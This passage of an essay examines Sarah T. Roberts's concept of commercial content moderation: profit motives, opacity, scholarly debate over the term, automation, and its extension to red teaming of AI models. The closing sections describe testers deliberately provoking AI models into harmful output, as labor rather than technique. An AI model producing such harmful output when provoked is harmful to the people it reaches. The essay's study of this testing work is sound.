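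Some secrecy remained. The Intercept's *She Joined Facebook to Fight Terror* (2024) profiled Hannah Byrne, who had spent two years on the Meta team responsible for terrorism and "dangerous organizations", and described the policy she helped write as one of the most secretive of its kind. Even a complete rulebook could not settle the argument about profit, because a company can publish a rule and a respectable reason for it without revealing how much revenue influenced the decision.

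### What a surviving post can prove

Roberts's own description of the review process implies that a post can stay up without a moderator's approval. On many platforms, she writes, moderators look at a post only after a user has flagged it. A racist video with 40 views may be online because a moderator approved it, because it is awaiting review, or because nobody has complained. Only approval is a decision about that particular video. Waiting for complaints is also a company policy, and it saves money because users find the posts without pay.

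The inference is stronger for videos with larger audiences. If one in 10,000 viewers had reported the Adams video, YouTube would have received about 200 reports in two days. Someone at YouTube probably saw it and left it up. But a moderator could have done so under an exception for documentary footage, like MegaTech's, without taking Adams's side. Roberts also weakens her claim later in the chapter, when she asks how the video passed YouTube's screening and allows that moderators may have missed it. In a note, she adds that Adams's original upload seemed to have disappeared, but she doesn't say who took it down.

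The claim about money is harder to test because it can explain both why a company keeps a shocking video (to attract traffic) and why it removes one (to protect its brand). The advertisements Roberts noticed show that YouTube could earn money from upsetting videos, but not that it kept them for that reason. *Social Media, Content Moderation, and Technology* (2021) presents an economic model of a platform that moderates to maximize its revenue from advertising or subscriptions. Because the model assumes the profit motive, it can show what such a platform would do, but not that real moderation decisions follow from that motive.

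A better test is how MegaTech handled rule-breaking videos from people who made it money, which Max described. Popular uploaders could become "partners" and receive a share of the ad revenue from their videos. Normally, a violation meant removal and a strike against the account, and three strikes meant a ban. If the offender was an important partner, moderators sent the case to SecPol, which contacted the partner and explained the violation more precisely than the public guidelines did. The partner still had to take the video down. Max said the company might "bend" the rules slightly for partners but that, as far as he knew, it never left anything clearly objectionable up for them.

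On this evidence, money got the uploader gentler treatment but did not keep the video up. Max may not have known of every exception, and commercial interests can influence a rule when SecPol writes it, before any moderator applies it. Still, his account is the closest to a direct test in Roberts's interviews, and it counts against the simplest version of her claim.

Moderation also relies less on user flags than it once did. YouTube reported that automated systems flagged about 71% of the nearly 8.8 million videos it removed in the last quarter of 2018. A company that searches for violations itself has less excuse for leaving them up, although its software may still fail to recognize some.

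### From garbage to opacity

In "Digital Refuse", Roberts turned from the content that platforms leave up to the content they remove. She began with 50 shipping containers of Canadian garbage, including dirty adult diapers, which a company had sent from Vancouver to Manila labeled as recyclable material. Two years later, the owner still refused to take them back, and 29 had ended up in Philippine dumps. Roberts saw a parallel with moderation, because Western platforms increasingly sent their worst images to workers in the same poorer countries that received rich countries' garbage and old electronics.

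Roberts argued that distance hides the work from the people whose posts make it necessary. Layers of contractors, like the constant turnover at MegaTech, give a platform "plausible deniability" if a moderator is harmed, and a non-disclosure agreement may prevent that moderator from talking about the job even to get support. There is also a physical connection, because the computers and phones people use to make and moderate posts can later arrive in the Philippines as electronic waste.

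Roberts acknowledged that the comparison has limits. Moderators in air-conditioned offices don't face the physical dangers of dismantling electronics, and outsourcing jobs in the Philippines could be relatively well paid. The metaphor is also weak because everyone agrees a dirty diaper is garbage, while moderators have to decide whether a post is. Josh thought the Syrian and Mexican videos showed "the exact same content". Discard Studies' *No insides on the outsides* (2019) handles this better by treating discarding as something that any system does. It describes moderation as a series of decisions to delete or ignore, which emphasizes how a post becomes waste.

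*Digital detritus* (Roberts, 2018) discusses the public dispute over Facebook's removal of "The Terror of War", Nick Ut's photograph of a naked girl and other children fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam. The Norwegian writer Tom Egeland posted the photograph in 2016. According to The New Republic, Facebook deleted the post for nudity and suspended Egeland for 24 hours for criticizing the decision. It also removed a copy posted by Norway's prime minister, Erna Solberg. Facebook then restored the picture, citing its historical importance.

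Roberts used the case to introduce what she called a "logic of opacity", in which vague rules and hidden procedures leave users unable to tell why a post has disappeared. She also broadened the argument about profit. She contended that Facebook judges posts as commodities that attract views and advertising, and that it therefore saw a problem in the girl's nakedness but not in the violence of the war.

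Facebook's blanket rule against images of naked children, applied without regard to context, is enough to explain the removal. There are obvious legal and moral reasons for such a rule. The reversal is better evidence for Roberts's argument. Facebook changed its position after a newspaper and a prime minister objected and, as The Media Online noted, had to change the blanket rule as well. Josh had described the same pattern at MegaTech.

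Three years later, in *Abuse*, Roberts (2021) applied the idea of opacity to PhotoDNA, software that checks uploads against a database of known images of child sexual abuse. She credited it with sparing moderators from reviewing those images again. But the images a platform removes remain in an archive that the public can't inspect and that the victims may not know about. This departs from the garbage metaphor, since the platforms' system depends on keeping a record of what it throws out.

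Opacity can also affect posts that stay online. Gillespie (2022), in *Do Not Recommend*, criticized equating moderation with removal. Platforms may leave a borderline post up but make it harder to find. Blog of the APA's *The Democratic Perils of Hidden Moderation* (2025) gives examples such as a comment that only its author can see and a hashtag that no longer leads to a post, both without the user's knowledge. MegaTech's earlier age warnings, by contrast, at least told viewers that someone had made a judgment.

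## How scholars adopted and disputed the term

Journalists reported on Roberts's research before they adopted her term, "commercial content moderation". In November 2013, NPR quoted her in a story about the people who screen images of child sexual abuse. New Hampshire Public Radio's copy of the story, *Laboring In The Shadows To Keep The Web Free Of Child Porn* (2013), refers only to "content moderation". The University of Illinois iSchool restored the word "commercial" when it announced the interview.

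Adrian Chen's 2014 Wired report, "Unseen", drew on Roberts more directly. In *wired publishes piece on commercial content moderation ccm in philippines*, a blog post from the day the report came out, Roberts (2014) wrote that Chen had consulted her many times while writing it. The passage she quoted from Wired refers to "content moderators". In *Adrian Chen wins November Sidney for spotlighting the workers*, which announced a journalism prize for the report, the Hillman Foundation wrote that the industry calls these workers "content moderators" or "mods". So "commercial content moderation" was a researcher's term that the trade didn't use. In WNYC Studios' *The Unseen World of Content Moderation*, a radio interview that October, Chen called Roberts the only person he knew of doing serious research on the subject.

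Hemanshu Nigam, a consultant and former MySpace security chief, told Chen that there were "well over 100,000" moderators. The Hillman Foundation repeated the figure without naming Nigam, and the abstract of Roberts's 2019 book gives a similar total. The most familiar statistic about the workforce may come from one consultant's estimate.

### The Atlantic essay and the UCLA conference

Roberts introduced the term to general readers in March 2017, when she wrote in The Atlantic, "I call it commercial content moderation, or CCM" (Roberts, in *Social Media’s Silent Filter*). After the 2016 American election, the public was arguing about fake news and algorithms, and Roberts objected that the debate left out the people who decided what stayed online. She called their work an editorial practice, which challenged Facebook's claim that it was not a media company.

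The definition had also changed by 2017, when *Social Media's Silent Filter* defined CCM as "the large-scale screening by humans of content uploaded to social-media sites". This is easier to grasp than the dissertation's version, but it leaves out screening for companies that merely have a brand to protect. The new words "by humans" also exclude automated screening.

The following month, the historian of technology Marie Hicks shared the essay on a mailing list for historians of computing. Her subject line, "CCM and Hidden Digital Labor" (Hicks 2017), already used the abbreviation without spelling it out.

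In December 2017, Roberts convened a two-day conference at UCLA called "All Things in Moderation". The speakers included a Facebook employee, a former training supervisor of content reviewers at Myspace, and David Kaye, the United Nations expert on freedom of expression. UCLA presented it as a forum on CCM, but the program was broader. One panel was on "User-Generated Moderation", and the conference's subtitle ended with "Human and Machine".

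Two approaches to studying the subject appeared there. Nicolas Suzor, a legal scholar, compared how often different platforms removed hateful, sexual or violent posts, which researchers can measure from outside. Roberts distinguished these visible results from companies' internal practices and tools, which researchers can learn about only from insiders. She said some companies remained hostile to research.

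*The Basic Grossness of Humans*, The Atlantic's report on the conference (Madrigal, 2017), adopted the term and credited Roberts with it. But it said moderation was once generally a volunteer activity and then "became" commercial as social media grew. Roberts had coined the term to separate two practices that existed at the same time. Volunteers still run the discussion groups on Reddit, one of the largest social media sites, so commercial moderation didn't replace volunteer moderation.

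Two months later, Roberts chaired a panel on moderators' hiring, training and wellbeing at a gathering of technology companies at Santa Clara University. Her essay for the event, published by Techdirt as *Commercial Content Moderation And Worker Wellness*, uses the full term in its title. Santa Clara University's *notes from a content moderation conference* also uses it, but in a sentence paraphrasing Roberts.

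### Using the term and citing Roberts

Scholars can cite Roberts's 2016 chapter without adopting her concept. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) does adopt her phrase, saying that the testing of AI models "echoes the early days of commercial content moderation", with no quotation marks around the term and no citation at that point. Scholars who adopt a term usually use it this way because they expect readers to know what it means. Elsewhere, the essay mostly uses "content moderation" and cites Roberts for other points, such as the tendency to overlook human labor.

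*Locating Risk* (2025), a paper on how to warn workers about harmful material, uses the idea of commercial content moderation but not the term. It cites Roberts's chapter, among other works, for the observation that these workers range from in-house employees to people on crowdwork platforms, two of the four arrangements in her taxonomy. *AURA* (2024), a paper on related work, lists the chapter in its references beside studies of volunteer moderators, but that alone doesn't show whether it accepts the division between commercial and volunteer moderation.

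Even Roberts doesn't always use the word "commercial". *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming*, a 2024 workshop proposal she co-wrote with eleven others, refers simply to "content moderation". Psychologists at the outsourcing company TaskUs wrote about "professional content moderators". Researchers seem to use the adjective mainly to distinguish paid workers from volunteers. Elsewhere many drop it, perhaps because readers now assume that moderators are paid.

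### Moderation as what a platform does

Tarleton Gillespie, a scholar of media and technology, started with the platform rather than the worker. His 2018 book, *Custodians of the Internet*, opens with a member of YouTube's policy team who would ideally do only basic upkeep but keeps meeting ambiguous cases. Axios' *What we're reading* (2018) summarizes the book as arguing that choices about what to delete and whom to ban are central to a platform's identity, although people tend to think of moderation as a thankless cleanup task.

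In *Moderation Is The Commodity* (2018), a Techdirt extract from the book, Gillespie contends that platforms amplify some kinds of speech and moderate away others while claiming to be impartial conduits. The title refers to the economic side of this claim. Anyone can host files, so the service a platform offers its users is selecting content. An essay in the technology magazine Logic states the premise more bluntly, saying that platforms must moderate "in some form or another".

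Unlike CCM, Gillespie's concept of moderation covers a platform that replaces every paid moderator with software, volunteers or a ranking system. His book has a chapter on whether to remove material or filter it, a choice that may affect users even when no worker has looked at their posts. Roberts's concept is less useful for analyzing that choice because it begins with a person screening a post.

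But Gillespie's thesis doesn't explain why MegaTech's moderators had to leave after a year, or why the company sent spam and pornography to India, since a platform with permanent, well-paid staff could apply the same rules. Roberts's concept also covers workers whose client has no platform, only a Facebook page. The two accounts are compatible and differ mostly in where they start. Gillespie gave one of the book's eight chapters to "The Human Labor of Moderation".

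### Moderation as private government

In another account, published in 2018, the legal scholar Kate Klonick called platforms the "New Governors" of online speech. She argued that courts and lawmakers should treat platforms as private systems of governance rather than rely on the older analogies they had tended to use. On this view, a platform's rules help determine who can take part in public culture, yet the platform has little direct accountability to the people it governs. Klonick wanted any regulation to reflect how and why companies moderate, so that it would not undermine the internet's democratizing effects.

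The governance account is better than CCM at describing how rules develop. Gillespie and Shaw credit Klonick with recording the earliest approach, "Feel bad? Take it down", which relied on a moderator's gut reaction. MegaTech's detailed rulebook shows how far companies later moved from that approach. Klonick's framework also gives users a clear complaint when a post disappears, which is that someone with power over them acted without offering an explanation or an appeal.

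Facebook's 2018 reforms show what this framework can miss. Publishing the internal guidelines and letting users appeal improved governance, but neither changed moderators' contracts or quotas. Appeals even created more work for moderators, though users may see them as a right, because Facebook promised that a person would review each one. Roberts's concept draws attention to moderators' working conditions but explains little about what makes a rule legitimate. Max would still have objected to the blackface rule even if MegaTech had hired its moderators permanently and given them health insurance.

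### Is payment the right dividing line?

Research on volunteer moderators challenges Roberts's term more directly, because it questions the word "commercial". Postigo's work had already shown that AOL benefited from unpaid moderators. In *The Civic Labor of Volunteer Moderators Online*, J. Nathan Matias (2019) studied moderators on Reddit and found that neither "unpaid employee" nor "hobbyist" described them well. They had to justify their authority to the company, their communities and one another. Matias called this mixture of work and public service "civic labor".

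In *Measuring the Monetary Value of Online Volunteer Work* (2022), Hanlin Li, Brent Hecht and Stevie Chancellor used logs of moderators' activity to estimate that Reddit's volunteers together worked at least 466 hours a day in 2020. They valued this work at $3.4 million a year, using $20 an hour as the typical American rate for comparable paid moderation. The figure is a minimum, and it reflects the cost of replacing the logged hours more than the value of a well-run community to Reddit. The method also depends on Roberts's distinction between paid and volunteer moderation, since the researchers used the market rate for paid work to value unpaid work.

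These studies show that whether people are paid is a poor guide to who creates value for a company, and it may also be a poor guide to who suffers. *AURA*'s references include a study of why volunteers quit, with burnout and conflict in its title. Melinda Green, who had moderated both for pay and as a volunteer, blamed much of her distress at YouNews on her lack of control, which suggests that control may matter more than pay.

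Payment still matters for questions about working conditions and employers' obligations. Volunteers can usually leave without losing income, and nobody sets them an hourly quota. Paid moderators can demand wages, insurance or compensation from their employer, or from several companies that each say another one is the employer. "Commercial" is the right word for these questions, but it works less well for identifying everyone whose moderation earns money for a platform.

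### What software took over

In 2014 Roberts judged that most image and video review needed people because software couldn't recognize what the images and videos showed. One kind of screening was already automated on a huge scale. According to NHPR, Twitter began running every uploaded photograph through PhotoDNA in 2013. But the program could find copies of a child sexual abuse image only after a person had identified it, and matching a known image is much easier than understanding a new one.

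By 2017 Roberts was saying that platforms used human moderators because much video was too complex for computer vision and because human review was cheaper. Cost matters for any forecast of whether software will replace moderators, because a company might keep them even after software could do the work if they cost less. A company could also replace them with a cheap program that does the job worse.

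Companies at the time described dividing moderation between software and human reviewers. Facebook wrote in *Hard Questions* (2018) that AI helped it remove much of the prohibited material, sometimes before anyone saw it, but that it still relied on thousands of reviewers, particularly for hate speech and bullying, where context is important. Speakers at the Santa Clara conference agreed that AI would help but would not "save us". YouTube's 2018 figures on automated flagging are consistent with this division, since a person may still decide whether to remove a video that software has flagged.

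The balance shifted further during the COVID-19 pandemic, when many platforms rapidly adopted automated moderation. In April 2020, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argued that it must be temporary, transparent and easy to appeal. In *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, however, EFF's York and McSherry (2026) accept automation as permanent. In the second part of their series, they call for accountability to keep pace with it.

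The 2014 claim is therefore out of date as a statement about machines. AI models can now describe a photograph or follow what happens in a video, so recognition is no longer the main obstacle. But they still make mistakes. York and McSherry cite leaked Meta documents showing that algorithms built to detect terrorist content had gone wrong at a rate they call jarring. Some mistakes are errors of judgment, since a program may recognize a militant group's flag and still fail to tell propaganda from a news report.

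Companies can also decide to automate less. In January 2025, Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced in *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes* that the company would no longer use automated systems to search for every kind of violation, only for illegal and severe ones such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation and fraud. For lesser violations, it would return to the older practice of waiting for users' reports. Kaplan said Meta was making the change because the systems had removed too many harmless posts.

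People also still do the work. The 2026 survey of African moderators included 51 who were in the job at the time. A worldwide total is harder to establish. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to report how many people moderate for their European services, by official EU language, and how accurate their automated tools are. Roberts criticized Facebook for omitting this sort of detail from its 2012 diagram. But the required count covers only the EU service, so it doesn't show how many people a platform employs to review posts elsewhere.

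*Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports that some moderation workers struggled to fit automated tools into their routines, including tools designed to limit what they had to see. The paper also relays users' complaints that automated systems wrongly flag posts about LGBTQ+ subjects, which can send harmless material to human reviewers.

Roberts had raised a different objection in The Atlantic, arguing that full automation would remove the people who question the rules and might tell outsiders about them. Her research supports the point about telling outsiders, because a moderator had to break a non-disclosure agreement to tell her how MegaTech treated footage from Syria. The point about questioning the rules is weaker, since Max's objections never changed the blackface rule.

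### From moderators to AI testers

Several researchers have applied what they learned from moderation to "red teaming", in which people deliberately provoke an AI model into producing harmful or incorrect output so that its developer can fix the problem. Gillespie and colleagues make the fullest comparison. Testers look for many of the same harms as moderators, including hate speech, graphic violence and child abuse. Social media companies first gave moderation to their own employees, whose backgrounds made some harms easier to notice than others, and later sent much of it to contractors. The researchers see AI companies following the same course.

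Roberts's taxonomy fits this work well. Testers include in-house employees, staff at boutique safety firms and overseas outsourcing vendors, and crowdworkers. In one early project, Anthropic recruited several hundred untrained crowdworkers and told them to "make the AI behave badly". Other testers are volunteers. More than 2,000 people tested language models at the hacking conference DEF CON in 2023, and companies have rewarded outside experts with model access or prestige instead of money. A concept based on pay would exclude many of them, as it would Reddit's moderators.

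Red teaming also differs from moderation, which weakens the analogy. A model's output is not user-generated content, so red teaming falls outside Roberts's original definition. She had described moderators as processing what other people made, whereas a red-teamer has to invent harmful requests, perhaps by posing as a trafficker or a racist. Gillespie and colleagues warn that this can cause "moral injury", the distress of acting against one's own values. They acknowledge that little research existed on red-teamers' mental health when they wrote, so their warning rests partly on what happened to moderators.

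They also say that expecting such work to be automated away soon is wrong and a distraction. Their better point is that people are doing the work now, and companies can improve their conditions whatever happens later. Long-range predictions about moderation have a mixed record. In 2014 Chen expected it to need "probably more and more people", and platforms have since automated much of it.

*Locating Risk* uses a broader label, "responsible AI content work", for annotating data, moderating posts or testing models for safety. Annotators label examples, including hateful or violent ones, so that a model can learn to recognize or avoid them. Roberts's 2019 book had already listed training AI systems among moderators' tasks, so the same worker may both moderate and annotate. *AURA* cites her chapter and a Time investigation of Kenyan workers who earned less than $2 an hour on a project for OpenAI.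 In Tech Policy Press' *data workers in their own voices*, the editor Justin Hendrix named Roberts's research on moderation when he introduced a discussion of data workers' accounts of their jobs.

Roberts took part in this shift herself. *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Milton and colleagues, 2024), which she wrote with eleven co-authors, proposed a workshop on who does red teaming, how companies recruit these people and how to protect them from harm. The proposal notes that non-disclosure agreements often hide the practice, a problem Roberts knew from MegaTech. This time she had insiders as co-authors, including the founder of Microsoft's AI red team and an OpenAI researcher who led red-teaming efforts there.

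Roberts's recent public comments go beyond labor. In October 2026, in UCLA's *Midterms, AI and the battle for digital control*, she said that AI data centers use a great deal of electricity and hire very few people. She described social media companies as "far from neutral", with an unequaled ability to restrict or amplify what people see. She also criticized Section 230, the 1996 American law that shields platforms from liability for much of what their users post. These complaints about power without accountability are closer to Klonick's subject than to the contract workers Roberts first studied.
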